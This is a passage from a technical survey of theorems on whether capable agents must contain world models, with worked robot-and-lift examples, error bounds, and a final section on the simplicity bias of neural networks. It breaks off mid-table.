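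Their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), works through an example. The agent's decision D affects a variable B, which may affect another variable A. All three are either 0 or 1, and the agent gets 1 if D matches A and 0 otherwise. Forcing B to 0 stops D from affecting it, so the outsider can proceed as before, applying this intervention with probability q and otherwise forcing A to 1. The optimal decision changes at q = 5/7, so A is 0 with probability 0.7 when B is 0. Repeating the procedure with B forced to 1 gives a probability of 0.1, so B affects A.

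The method doesn't reveal how D affects B. Ceriscioli and Mohan assume the outsider already knows which variables the decision affects directly, and with what probabilities. In Richens and Everitt's setting, the decision affects only utility. So neither result, in its basic form, recovers the immediate effects of the agent's actions, which are a central part of a world model.

Ceriscioli and Mohan get further with decisions that repeat over time. They look at two consecutive steps and treat the earlier action as an ordinary variable that the outsider can intervene on. The outsider can then infer from the agent's later decision how the state depends on the previous state and action, which is a world model in the usual sense. The outsider still has to know the reward function and any effects an action has within the same step.

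The result requires the agent to be exactly optimal under every mixture of local interventions. When they wrote the workshop paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan were still working on the case where the agent has some regret. Their algorithm's running time also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Richens and colleagues avoid these interventions by keeping the environment fixed and varying the agent's goals. However, an agent can succeed at many goals without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

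## World models from success at many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent does well enough at goals that take enough steps, an outsider can work out from its policy how the environment responds to its actions. The theorem allows some regret and doesn't require minimality in any sense, but it assumes the agent does well across a demanding family of tasks.

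### Environments, goals and agents

The environment is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, the agent always sees the current state, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes mistakes that the agent can't undo, such as riding a lift that might trap it for good.

A goal specifies a set of acceptable states and actions, and whether the agent must reach one of them now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. For example, "eventually get to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher at the next step" is a sequence of depth two. A composite goal joins several sequences with "or", and its depth is that of its longest sequence. A maintenance robot, for instance, might have to either repair a machine through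 a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal and a history and returns an action. For every goal of depth n or less, it must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate.

### The error bound

Let p be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. According to Theorem 1, an outsider can compute an estimate p̂ from the policy such that

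|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If p is 0.5, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075, so the estimate lies between about 0.425 and 0.575. Halving the bound requires goals about four times as deep.

The bound is zero if p is 0 or 1, because an agent with a failure rate below 1 can never commit to something impossible when it has an alternative. For rare transitions, the bound is small but too large relative to p to be useful. If p is 0.001, the bound for the same n and δ is about 0.0047, nearly five times p. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with some regret or a limited depth may not have to learn some rare transitions.

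### The proof

Suppose the parcel robot's lift reaches the top floor half the time, and the robot can always get back to the hall. An outsider gives it this either-or goal:

- flash a green light now, then ride the lift 50 times and arrive at most k times, or
- flash a red light now, then ride the lift 50 times and arrive more than k times.

The lights don't affect the lift, but the first flash commits the robot to one half of the goal, so the outsider can see which half it chose before its first ride. Each ride uses two sub-goals, one for getting to the hall and taking the lift and one for the result. The flash adds one more, so a goal with 50 rides has depth 101.

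Once the robot has committed, it can't influence the number of arrivals, X, because the goal requires it to take the lift every time. X therefore has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 50 coin tosses. The probability of at most 24 arrivals is about 0.44, and the probability of at most 25 is about 0.56. An optimal robot flashes red for every k up to 24 and green from 25 onwards. The outsider divides the switching point by the number of rides and gets 25/50 = 0.5.

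A robot with some regret may choose the less likely half of the goal, provided that half is at least (1 − δ) times as likely as the other. If the robot switches at k*, then P(X ≤ k*) and P(X ≥ k*) must both be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). The table shows what this allows when p is 0.5.

| Failure rate δ | Possible switching points | Possible estimates of p | Error bound in Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
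| 0 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.071 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 23 to 27 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.100 |
| 0.9 | 20 to 30 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.224 |

The bound comes from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which limits how much probability any distribution can have far from its mean. With N rides, it gives

|k* − Np| ≤ √[Np(1 − p) / (1 − δ)].

Dividing by N and substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives Theorem 1. Chebyshev's inequality is loose for the binomial distribution because it holds for every distribution. An outsider who saw the robot switch at 25 and knew that δ was 0.1 could conclude directly from the binomial distribution that p was between about 0.485 and 0.515.

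The example also shows why rare transitions are hard to recover. If the lift arrived only 1% of the time, the chance of no arrivals in 50 rides would be about 61%. An optimal robot would then choose "at most k" for every k, just as it would if the lift never arrived.

To recover the whole world model, the outsider has to repeat the procedure for every transition. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of goals as the depth times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For 20 states, 5 actions and a depth of 101, the agent must meet the bound on all 202,000 goals.

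In principle, depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at depth 1,001 has the same error bound, about 0.071, as an optimal agent at depth 101. But a worst-case bound is harder to satisfy for deeper goals, so Lu and colleagues prefer to require a low failure rate at a small depth. They also define a separate set of goals for each transition, so that an agent can have an accurate model of one part of its environment without being good at everything.

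### Agents that look only one step ahead

Now suppose every goal concerns only where the robot will be after its next action. For each set of acceptable places, an optimal robot picks the action most likely to take it to one of them. Theorem 2 states that the robot's policy then places no limit on any transition probability beyond the requirement that it lie between 0 and 1. To prove this, Richens and colleagues consider an environment in which all actions have identical effects. Every action is then optimal for every one-step goal, so any policy for these goals is compatible with any value of p.

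The result holds even without ties between actions, although this proof relies on them. Suppose the lift reaches the top floor with probability 0.8 and the stairs with probability 0.6. In a second building, 90% of the time a random event determines where the robot ends up, whatever it does. The rest of the time, the building works like the first. The differences in probability between actions are then a tenth as large, but each one-step goal still has the same best action. The lift's overall probability of reaching the top floor could be anything from 0.08 to 0.98, depending on how often the random event puts the robot there, and a more frequent event would widen this range. An observer can therefore learn from the robot's choices which action makes an outcome more likely, but not how likely the outcome is.

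Exact optimality on a narrow family of tasks can therefore reveal less than a loose regret bound on a family of deep goals. A perfect one-step agent gives no estimate of p, while an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives a good estimate if its goals are deep enough.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of data. They then queried the agents using goals with maximum depths from 10 to 600.

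The agents failed some goals completely at every depth and with every amount of training data. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, so Theorem 1 gave no guarantee about their world models. The method still recovered fairly accurate models. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155. Richens and colleagues also measured how deep the goals could get before an agent's average regret exceeded 0.04. The average error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of this depth, similar to what the theorem predicts when worst-case regret is bounded.

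However, these agents had world models from the start, because each one estimated the transition probabilities from its data and planned with those estimates. The recovery method used only the agents' choices. The error that remained at large depths is about what we would expect from the agents' own estimates. 10,000 steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action give about 100 observations of each, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03. Deeper goals let an outsider recover the agent's model more precisely without making the model itself more accurate.

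The experiment is good evidence that the recovery method can work when the worst-case assumption fails, but it provides little evidence about whether agents without a built-in model acquire one. The link between goal depth and accuracy is unsurprising here, since more data gave the agents better models, which let them achieve deeper goals.

### Recovering the model from values

Letcher and colleagues studied agents without a built-in model. For each goal, their agents learn *Q-values*, which estimate the total discounted reward from taking an action in a given state and then following the agent's policy. The outsider sees the Q-values, the policy and the reward functions.

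The Q-values for a single goal may not be enough to determine the transition probabilities. In a maze whose only reward is at the exit, two squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so the Q-values don't show which of them an action leads to. Each additional goal gives another linear equation in the transition probabilities, and with as many suitable goals as there are states, the equations determine them exactly. If every action has only one possible outcome, almost any single reward function is enough, though the maze's is an exception.

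In one experiment, Letcher and colleagues trained agents, without an explicit world model, to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four target positions. The world models they extracted from these agents were so accurate that policies trained entirely inside them were nearly optimal in the original simulation. This held even when the task was to reach a certain speed, although the agents had trained only on positions.

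### Recovering the model from optimal actions

Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, asks what the outsider can still learn about the world by seeing only which actions are optimal for each reward function of a certain form. The reward may depend on the state alone, on the state and the action, or on the state, the action and the next state. In all three cases the agent is exactly optimal for discounted reward over an unlimited future.

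Suppose a robot is in either the hall or the library, and at each step it takes the lift or the stairs. For each of two buildings, the table gives the probability that the robot is in the library after the step. The discount rate is 0.5.

| Starting room and action | First building | Second building |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, stairs | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Hall, lift | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| Library, stairs | 0.2 | 0.85 |
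| Library, lift | 0.4 | 0.95 |

If the reward depends only on the room, an optimal robot takes the lift when the library has the higher reward and the stairs when the hall does. It would do the same in any two-room building where the lift is more likely than the stairs to lead to the library from either room. Its choices therefore show which action is more likely to lead to the library, but not how much more likely.

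If the reward also depends on the action, the outsider can add a reward for taking the stairs and find the amount at which the robot switches from the lift to the stairs. This amount shows how much more the lift is worth to the robot. Knowing it rules out many buildings, but doesn't distinguish the two in the table. The lift raises the chance of being in the library by 0.2 in the first building and by only 0.1 in the second. But the robot tends to stay where it is in the second building, so starting in the library instead of the hall makes twice as much difference to its future reward. The two effects cancel exactly for every reward of this form.

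Batra proves that this is the only kind of ambiguity left. Two sets of transition probabilities give the same optimal actions for all state-action rewards exactly when a single matrix L converts the state values under the first set into those under the second, V′ = LV, for every policy and every reward. In the example, L doubles the difference in value between the rooms. With n states, m actions in each and no zero probabilities, the transition probabilities have mn(n − 1) free parameters, and the optimal actions leave an n(n − 1)-dimensional family of possibilities. For the robot, two of the four parameters remain undetermined.

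Finally, suppose the reward also depends on the next state. The outsider gives the robot a reward of 0.2 for taking the lift from the hall and arriving in the library, −0.8 if the lift leaves it in the hall, and zero in all other cases. In the first building, the expected reward for taking the lift from the hall is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so both actions are optimal. In the second, it is −0.65, so only the stairs are optimal in the hall.

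Rewards of this last form determine every transition probability in states where the agent has at least two actions. If a state has only one action, the agent's behavior there reveals nothing, but what happens in that state usually affects its choices elsewhere. As long as the agent has a choice in at least one state, the exceptions have measure zero among environments whose transition probabilities are all positive.

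An optimal agent with a long horizon may not reveal a world model. The goals in Richens and colleagues' proof do reveal one, partly because they refer to particular transitions, such as taking the lift from the hall and being on the top floor at the next step. Batra's result requires the agent to be exactly optimal for infinitely many rewards. It is still an open question how much a finite set of rewards or approximately optimal actions would reveal.

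### New goals and new environments

Richens and colleagues distinguish *task generalisation* (coping with new goals) from *domain generalisation* (coping with changes to the environment). They argue that an agent needs strictly more knowledge for domain generalisation than for task generalisation.

In the earlier factory example, hot machines often have faulty bearings. A maintenance robot can plan for any goal about the machines if it knows how likely each combination of temperature and bearing condition is after each of its actions, because success depends only on these joint probabilities. It doesn't need to know whether heat causes faults or faults cause heat within a single step, and almost any set of joint probabilities is compatible with both. But the robot would need to know which causes which to predict how many bearings would fail if someone else heated all the machines.

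The robot may still know a lot about causes. If one of its actions heats a machine, its transition probabilities include the effect of that action on the bearing. It can lack causal knowledge only about changes that none of its actions would make.

The example proves that task generalisation doesn't require all the causal knowledge that domain generalisation does. It is less clear whether domain generalisation requires everything that task generalisation does, because the 2025 theorem recovers the effects of the agent's actions and the 2024 theorem on distribution shifts doesn't. The claim that domain generalisation requires "strictly more" causal knowledge therefore needs a theorem about agents that are robust to shifts and also change their environment, as in Ceriscioli and Mohan's extension to repeated decisions.

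### Does the agent use the model?

Richens and colleagues called the conference version of their paper *General agents need world models*. The later title replaces "need" with "contain", which is closer to what they prove. An agent can satisfy the theorem without planning, as the parcel robot does with its lookup table, and Richens and colleagues make no claim about what such an agent knows in any deeper sense.

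They also conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, and that this favours designs with an explicit world model. The first claim is right if it means that training must somehow give the policy the information a world model contains. The second doesn't follow, because training without an explicit model may do this well, as it did for Letcher and colleagues' simulated arm.

Richens and colleagues hope that people will use extracted models to check the plans of agents that understand their environment better than their supervisors do. The extraction method works without access to the agent's internal workings, and it gets more accurate as the agent gets more capable. But whoever uses it must already have a list of the environment's states and be able to express goals in terms of them, which may be the hardest part when the supervisors don't understand the environment.

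The method can also miss an accurate model if the agent plans badly. Such an agent may fail many goals, so its choices give poor estimates, but researchers might still find the model by examining its internal activity. Richens and colleagues also describe a way to recover the agent's own model, whether or not it is accurate. They use the same procedure but assume that the agent performs well according to its own model instead of in the real environment. Since this variant assumes that the agent has a model, it can't be used to prove that the agent has one.

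## World models from average success, randomness and partial observation

The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes a worst-case regret bound, a deterministic policy and an agent that always sees the true state. Several papers from 2026 relax these conditions, but they usually reach a weaker conclusion or use a different set of test goals.

### Uniform bounds on long goals

Lu and colleagues argue that an imperfect agent can't satisfy the same regret bound on goals of every length. For example, a robot might complete a delivery round with 95% of the best possible probability, and a longer goal might require N rounds with a return to the start after each. If the robot behaves the same way every time, its chance of completing the longer goal is at most 0.95ᴺ of the best possible. For 45 rounds this is below 10%, so the robot violates even a bound that permits a failure rate of 0.9.

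The argument's weak point is its assumption that the robot behaves the same way every time. A policy receives the goal as an input, so it could handle the long goal perfectly and the short one badly. If a policy with memory were optimal for every goal except one, and achieved 95% of the best probability on that one, its worst-case regret would be 0.05 at every depth.

Lu and colleagues state their result only for deterministic policies without memory, which allow a shorter proof. Suppose the goal requires a robot in the hall to take the lift now and, at some later time, to take the stairs from the hall. A deterministic robot without memory does the same thing whenever it is in the hall, so it always fails. A robot with memory always succeeds, provided it can get back to the hall. A goal of depth two therefore breaks every bound, and the impossibility comes from the lack of memory. For agents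 with memory, the repetition argument shows only how fast small errors add up if the agent makes them afresh in each round.

### Certifying one transition at a time

Instead of a uniform bound, Lu and colleagues ask for good performance on goals that test a single transition. In the lift example, the robot must commit either to exactly r successful rides out of n or to exactly r + 1. The outsider finds the lowest r for which the robot prefers r and estimates the lift's reliability as (r + ½)/(n + 1). If the failure rate δ on these goals is below ½, the error satisfies

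|p̂ − p| ≤ 1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

For a lift that works half the time, with 100 rides and a failure rate of 0.01, this gives 0.008, while the 2025 bound gives 0.050 for the same number of rides.

The second term doesn't shrink as n grows, because neighbouring counts have almost the same probability. With 500 rides and a failure rate of 0.1, the robot may switch anywhere from r = 237 to r = 263, so the estimate can be anything from 0.474 to 0.526. The older goals, which require "at most k" or "more than k" successes, would narrow the estimate to between 0.498 and 0.502. The new bound is tighter for small n because its proof avoids the loose Chebyshev inequality, not because the new goals provide more information.

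The certification algorithm also takes the true transition probability as an input. It computes which probabilities would make the agent's choices acceptable, and certifies the transition only if the true probability is among them. Lu and colleagues defend this because the estimate itself uses only the agent's behaviour, and testers can often get the true value from a simulator or logged data. They want to find out where the agent's model is right, not to learn about the environment.

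That is a sensible aim for an audit, but it makes some of the experimental results unsurprising. In a random environment with 20 states, the error of the certified estimates fell as n grew, while the error of the others stayed high. A filter that removes estimates that conflict with the truth was bound to have roughly this effect. In a maze with 625 squares, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to use a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

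An agent's choices can be misleading outside the certified transitions. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct an environment in which the same behaviour would have met the bound. An outsider who assumed the agent was competent could therefore infer a false model.

### From regret to wrong bets

Nayebi assumes only that regret is low on average, and he lets the agent act at random. His proofs treat each test goal as a bet between two outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. Let the likelier outcome have probability ½ + m, where m is the *margin*, and let w be the probability that the agent bets on the other one. The agent then wins with probability

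(1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw.

The best possible probability is ½ + m, so the regret, measured as a ratio, is

δ = 2mw / (½ + m) = 4mw / (1 + 2m).

Solving for w gives w = δ(1 + 2m) / (4m). With a margin of 0.25 and a regret of 0.05, the agent makes the wrong bet with probability 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075. The table gives the result for other margins at the same regret.

| Probability of the likelier outcome | Margin | Probability of the wrong bet |
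|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.056 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.150 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 | No limit |

Low regret therefore forces the agent to get most clear cases right but allows it to get close ones wrong. If the average regret over many bets is 0.05, and half of the bets have a margin of at least 0.25, the agent can be wrong on up to 15% of that half, since it may have no regret on the other half.

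### Recovering a model from average regret

For an agent that sees the full state, Nayebi uses the same "at most k" and "more than k" goals as the 2025 theorem. The outsider records how often the agent chooses "more than k" for each k from 0 to n, then adds up these probabilities, subtracts ½ and divides by n to estimate the transition probability. An optimal robot facing 50 rides in a lift that works half the time chooses "more than k" for the 25 values of k from 0 to 24, so the estimate is 24.5/50 = 0.49.

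Averaged over all transitions, the error is at most

1.73/√n + 1.5δ̄,

plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. Here δ̄ is the average regret over all the test goals, and the constants come from counting bets with a margin below 0.25 as possibly wrong. Only about √n values of k give such close bets, so their share falls as n grows. A different cut-off changes the constants, but can't bring the second one below 1.

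Longer goals therefore don't remove the part of the error that comes from regret, although they do in the 2025 theorem. An agent could make the wrong choice in every bet for one transition in twenty and the right choice in every bet for the others. Its average regret would be at most 0.05, but if one of the transitions it got wrong had a probability of 0.9, the outsider would estimate that probability at about 0.1.

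The condition becomes more demanding as the number of states grows. In an environment with 20 states, an agent could always commit to "at most k" for every transition. For a transition with probability p, this choice is wrong for about a fraction p of the values of k, so the agent's regret is about p. The probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so p averages 0.05 and the average regret is about 0.05. The agent's bets reveal nothing about the environment because they are always the same. At this regret, the theorem permits an average error of at least 0.05, and guessing that every transition has probability zero already gives an average error of 0.05. The theorem is informative only if the average regret is well below one divided by the number of states, or if the tests leave out most of the impossible transitions.

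Even with an exact transition model, you can't always tell what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi proves this with two environments that work like these two buildings. In the first, a hidden coin toss each morning either opens both the lift and the stairs or closes both. In the second, it opens one and closes the other. Each route works half the time in both buildings, so the transition probabilities are the same. But if a robot took the lift and arrived, the stairs would also have worked in the first building but not in the second.

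### Partial models

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) considers abstract actions, such as "pick up the red block". It calls a pair of a state and an abstract action an *affordance* if the action reliably has its intended result in that state. Its theorem recovers transition probabilities only for affordances, rather than for every pair of a state and an abstract action.

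The agent must be deterministic, and on any given task, the probability that its regret, measured as a difference, exceeds a limit ζ must be less than δ. With 100 attempts, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about a 3% chance that the error exceeds 0.105.

The proof also assumes that the agent breaks the limit independently on different tasks. The proof finds the switching point that best fits all the agent's choices, so the many right choices outweigh a few scattered mistakes. But when an agent has a wrong world model, its mistakes cluster together. A robot that believes a lift works 70% of the time, when the true figure is 50%, will bet wrongly for every k from 50 to 69. If violations were independent and each had a probability of 0.05, such a run would essentially never occur. The assumption therefore excludes the pattern of mistakes that a wrong model produces, which makes the conclusion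 much less surprising.

Khetarpal and colleagues also used a language model to predict the results of actions in a simulated block-moving task. With three blocks, a search found a reward after 2.75 simulations on average if the language model first picked out the afforded actions, but found none in four simulations without this step. This is evidence that partial models reduce the number of simulations a search needs, but it doesn't test the theorem, because they prompted the language model for its predictions rather than extracting them from a policy.

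Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) instead keep exact optimality and measure how much an agent with a single goal reveals about its environment, in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. Their agent follows a deterministic policy without memory that maximises one reward function over states. The observer knows the reward and at first considers all transition probabilities equally likely. With n states and m actions, learning the optimal policy gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

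The proof relies on symmetry. If we exchange the effects of the lift and the stairs in one room, the optimal policy exchanges the two actions in that room and stays the same elsewhere. Since ties have measure zero, each of the mⁿ possible policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is optimal leaves 1/mⁿ of the possible environments. With 20 states and 5 actions, it provides about 46 bits of information about an environment with 1,900 free parameters.

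The result holds for any reward that isn't constant, even one that varies only between 0.5 and 0.5001. With that reward, a robot that ignored the building would still be within 0.0001 of the best average reward, and its policy would carry no information. Harwood and colleagues ask whether one could bound the information in a policy whose performance is within δ of the best. The example shows that such a bound must depend on how much the reward varies as well as on δ.

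### Agents that act at random

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, keeps the worst-case bound but allows random policies, provided that the failure rate δ is below ½. This limit is needed because an agent can meet the bound for δ = ½ by guessing. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k", and then pursues its choice as well as possible, succeeds half the time whatever the transition probability is. The best possible success probability is at most 1, so the agent meets the bound on every test goal, even though its choices give no information about the transition probability.

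If the failure rate is below ½, the outsider looks for the largest k at which the agent chooses "more than k" at least as often as "at most k". The error still goes to zero as the number of attempts n grows, but the bound is looser than for deterministic agents. With 50 rides, a transition probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.12 instead of 0.075.

#### A smaller set of goals

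Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals. An either-or goal about 50 rides joins 2⁵⁰ sequences with "or", one for each possible pattern of successes and failures. He replaces such goals with ones that join only two sequences, such as "fail r times in a row or succeed s times in a row". The number of goals his proof uses grows only in proportion to n.

If the lift works with probability 0.8, an optimal robot prefers six failures in a row to 50 successes, because 0.2⁶ is larger than 0.8⁵⁰. But it prefers 50 successes to seven failures. The outsider can conclude from these two choices alone that the lift's reliability is between about 0.799 and 0.816. For deterministic agents that see the full state, the error falls in proportion to (log n)/n. Regret has little effect here, because each extra failure makes the run of failures five times less likely, so a 10% tolerance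 seldom changes the choice.

The drawback is that even the best policy almost always fails. The probability of fifty successes in a row is about 1 in 70,000, so a tester could hardly verify the agent's success rate by watching it. The method also depends on measuring regret as a ratio, because regret measured as a difference would be below 0.0001 whichever option the robot chose.

### Goals about hidden states

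Under partial observation, the agent's observations may not reveal the true state. Cifuentes proves that his bound for random policies still holds, even if every state looks the same to the agent. The bound can hold because the goals refer to the true states, and the agent can achieve them without knowing it.

Suppose a robot's sensors show nothing. After committing to "at most k" or "more than k" successful rides, it can move at random. It will eventually take the lift from the hall by chance, as many times as the goal requires. Because there is no deadline, moving at random is as good as any other plan. Cifuentes acknowledges this and concludes that the agent only has to work out which bet is more likely to succeed.

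The same is true of the test goals in the 2025 theorem, where the agent sees everything. Success on them is evidence that the agent can tell which outcomes are more likely, but not that it can navigate its environment. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if agents also had to be quick, because moving at random would then no longer be optimal.

An obvious remedy is to state the goals in terms of what the agent observes, but then the transition probabilities may no longer be recoverable. If every state looks the same, each policy produces the same observations in every environment, so the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. Less extremely, a lift might stop at either of two landings that look alike and lead to the same later observations. A robot could need to know how likely it is to reach a landing, but never which one. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions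 one can recover from such goals.

### Recovering predictions instead of states

Nayebi avoids the problem by asking only for the agent's predictions of its observations, which the agent can make without knowing what hidden states the environment has. A test consists of a series of actions and a set of observations that count as success. The probabilities of success on all the tests, given the agent's history, make up its *predictive state*.

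Bets at even odds are not enough to recover the predictive state, even if the agent is exactly optimal. Say a robot is about to open a parcel that contains either a red or a blue ball. The robot should bet on red whether the probability of red is 0.6 or 0.9, and the best answer to every other even bet about the parcel is also the same. An outsider can therefore learn which colour is more likely but not its probability.

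The solution is to offer the robot a choice between a bet on red and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and to vary that chance, much as the ticket prices vary in the example for Wentworth's theorem. With ten lotteries whose chances are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an optimal robot prefers red to six of them if red has a probability of 0.6, and to nine if the probability is 0.9. The outsider estimates the probability of red as the share of lotteries the robot turns down.

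For K lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, Nayebi proves that the mean squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and no regret, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.005 raises this limit to 0.11, and a regret of 0.05 raises it to 0.32. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the last figure is no better than guessing 0.5 every time, so the regret has to be very low for this method to work.

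The outsider has to repeat this for each history and test. Nayebi shows that a limited set of histories is enough to recover the whole updating rule if the predictions after each new action and observation are a linear function of the earlier predictions.

### What memory must keep apart

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* studies an agent that isn't told its goal or how its environment has changed. The agent has only its own stream of experience, so whatever it knows about its environment must be in its memory. Nayebi does tell the agent which bet it faces, but he also proves that an agent with low regret can't merge histories in its memory if they call for opposite, confident bets.

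To prove this, suppose two histories leave the agent with the same memory. It then bets "yes" with the same probability q after both. If "yes" is right after one history and "no" after the other, its probabilities of being wrong are 1 − q and q, which average ½ for any q. With margins of at least 0.25, the average regret for the pair is at least ½ × ⅔ = ⅓. An agent whose overall average regret is 0.05 can therefore merge histories in this way in at most 15% of cases, where a case is a pair of histories together with a test.

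For example, the parcel robot can't see the warning lamp from the hall, where it has to bet on whether the lift is working. The probability that the lift works is about 0.31 if the lamp was lit and about 0.97 if it wasn't. A robot that has forgotten the lamp does best by always betting that the lift works. Its regret is 0.56 after a lit lamp and zero otherwise, so the unweighted average over the two histories is 0.28. Weighting the histories by how often they occur lowers the average to about 0.14, because the lamp is lit on only 26% of days.

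Unlike the recovery theorems, this one constrains the agent's internal state. It needs less than the exact optimality that Wentworth's theorem assumes, but its conclusion is also weaker. The robot may merge two histories after which the lift works with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, since the same even-odds bet is right after both. As in Wentworth's theorem without minimality, a complete log would also satisfy the conclusion, and the memory that Nayebi calls "belief-like" need not contain any probabilities.

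He draws two further conclusions, both with rather ambitious names. The first, "informational modularity", applies when the tests fall into separate blocks. The theorem shows only that memory keeps the distinctions needed for each block, not that it stores them separately. It also guarantees little about rare blocks. If a tenth of the tests concern the kitchen, a robot with an average regret of 0.05 could have forgotten every distinction about the kitchen that calls for opposite bets with a margin of 0.25.

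The other conclusion is that an agent must keep track of hidden conditions that reverse which bets are best. Nayebi compares this memory to emotion because it can affect behaviour across many tasks, but he claims only a similarity in function. Even so, a heating system with a switch for summer and winter would meet the formal condition.

### Minimality returns

None of the results so far needs the agent to be minimal. Minimality becomes necessary when Nayebi asks whether two successful agents must have the same memory, because one of them could have low regret and still remember something useless, such as the colour of the caretaker's coat.

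To rule this out, he assumes that memory is *γ-minimal*. Given a history, a test has the label "yes" if its probability of success is at least ½ + γ, "no" if it is at most ½ − γ, and "undecided" otherwise. A γ-minimal agent has the same memory after any two histories that give every test the same label. The assumption limits only the distinctions that the agent stores.

The two agents' memories are the same except for names if both agents are γ-minimal, their regret approaches zero, and the tests include an opposite pair of confident bets for any two histories with different labels. Low regret forces each agent to separate histories with different labels, and minimality forces it to merge histories with the same label. The two assumptions play the same roles in Wentworth's theorem.

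Here, though, the two assumptions can contradict each other. With γ = 0.25, let one test succeed with probability 0.6 after one history and 0.4 after another, and let all other tests have equal probabilities after both. Every label is then the same for both histories, so a γ-minimal agent has to merge them. But the best bets differ, so merging the histories causes an average regret of about 0.17 on that test. If the test comes up with some fixed frequency, the regret can't approach zero, so no agent satisfies both assumptions. In this example, γ = 0.1 or less avoids the conflict because the labels then differ.

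Nayebi suggests that the result may help explain why different neural networks, and even networks and brains, develop similar representations. Under his theorem, success at the same tasks would produce such a match only if both systems also discarded every distinction that the tests don't reward. Even then, the match is only up to a change of names, so two memories could satisfy the theorem while representing the same history with completely different patterns of activity.

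## Are trained networks minimal?

Whether trained neural networks are minimal depends on which sense of the word a theorem uses.

Conant and Ashby's version, which forbids needless randomness, is the easiest to meet. A network with fixed weights always computes the same output from the same input. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next word. The software around it usually picks a word at random using those probabilities, but users can have it always pick the most probable one. Some reinforcement learning methods reward varied actions during training so that the agent explores. Designers therefore largely decide how random a network is. Short programs and small memories are harder to guarantee, and researchers have looked for both.

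### The bias towards simple functions

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly networks favour simple functions before any training. They mainly tested functions that give a yes-or-no answer to each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how short a standard compression method could make its list of 128 answers.

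The probability of a function with complexity K was roughly proportional to 2^(−K), so a function that takes ten fewer bits to describe was about a thousand times as likely. But the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. The two effects nearly cancel, so a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. If all functions were equally likely, it would almost always compute a complex one.

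To test whether this bias helps learning, they weakened it by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but that wasn't enough to offset the huge number of complex ones. They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the strings until the networks made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. Networks with the weaker bias did much worse when the correct function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. Wider initial weights also reduced accuracy on standard collections of digits and photographs.

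This is some of the best evidence for a prior like Ruffini's, in which each extra bit halves a program's probability. But a compressor that looks for repeated patterns can miss a short program, and a bias toward simple functions doesn't show that trained networks are minimal. The more strongly biased networks also tended to learn a function simpler than the correct one.

Part of the bias comes from the architecture, because far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complex ones. Gradient descent, the usual training method, may add to it. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compares gradient descent with a random choice among the networks that fit the training data perfectly. Such networks are too rare to find by guessing, so the paper uses a guided random walk to estimate how many there are at each level of test accuracy. The table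 gives the results for the paper's basic network, which had to sort images into ten categories.

| Training images | Digits, random choice | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random choice | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
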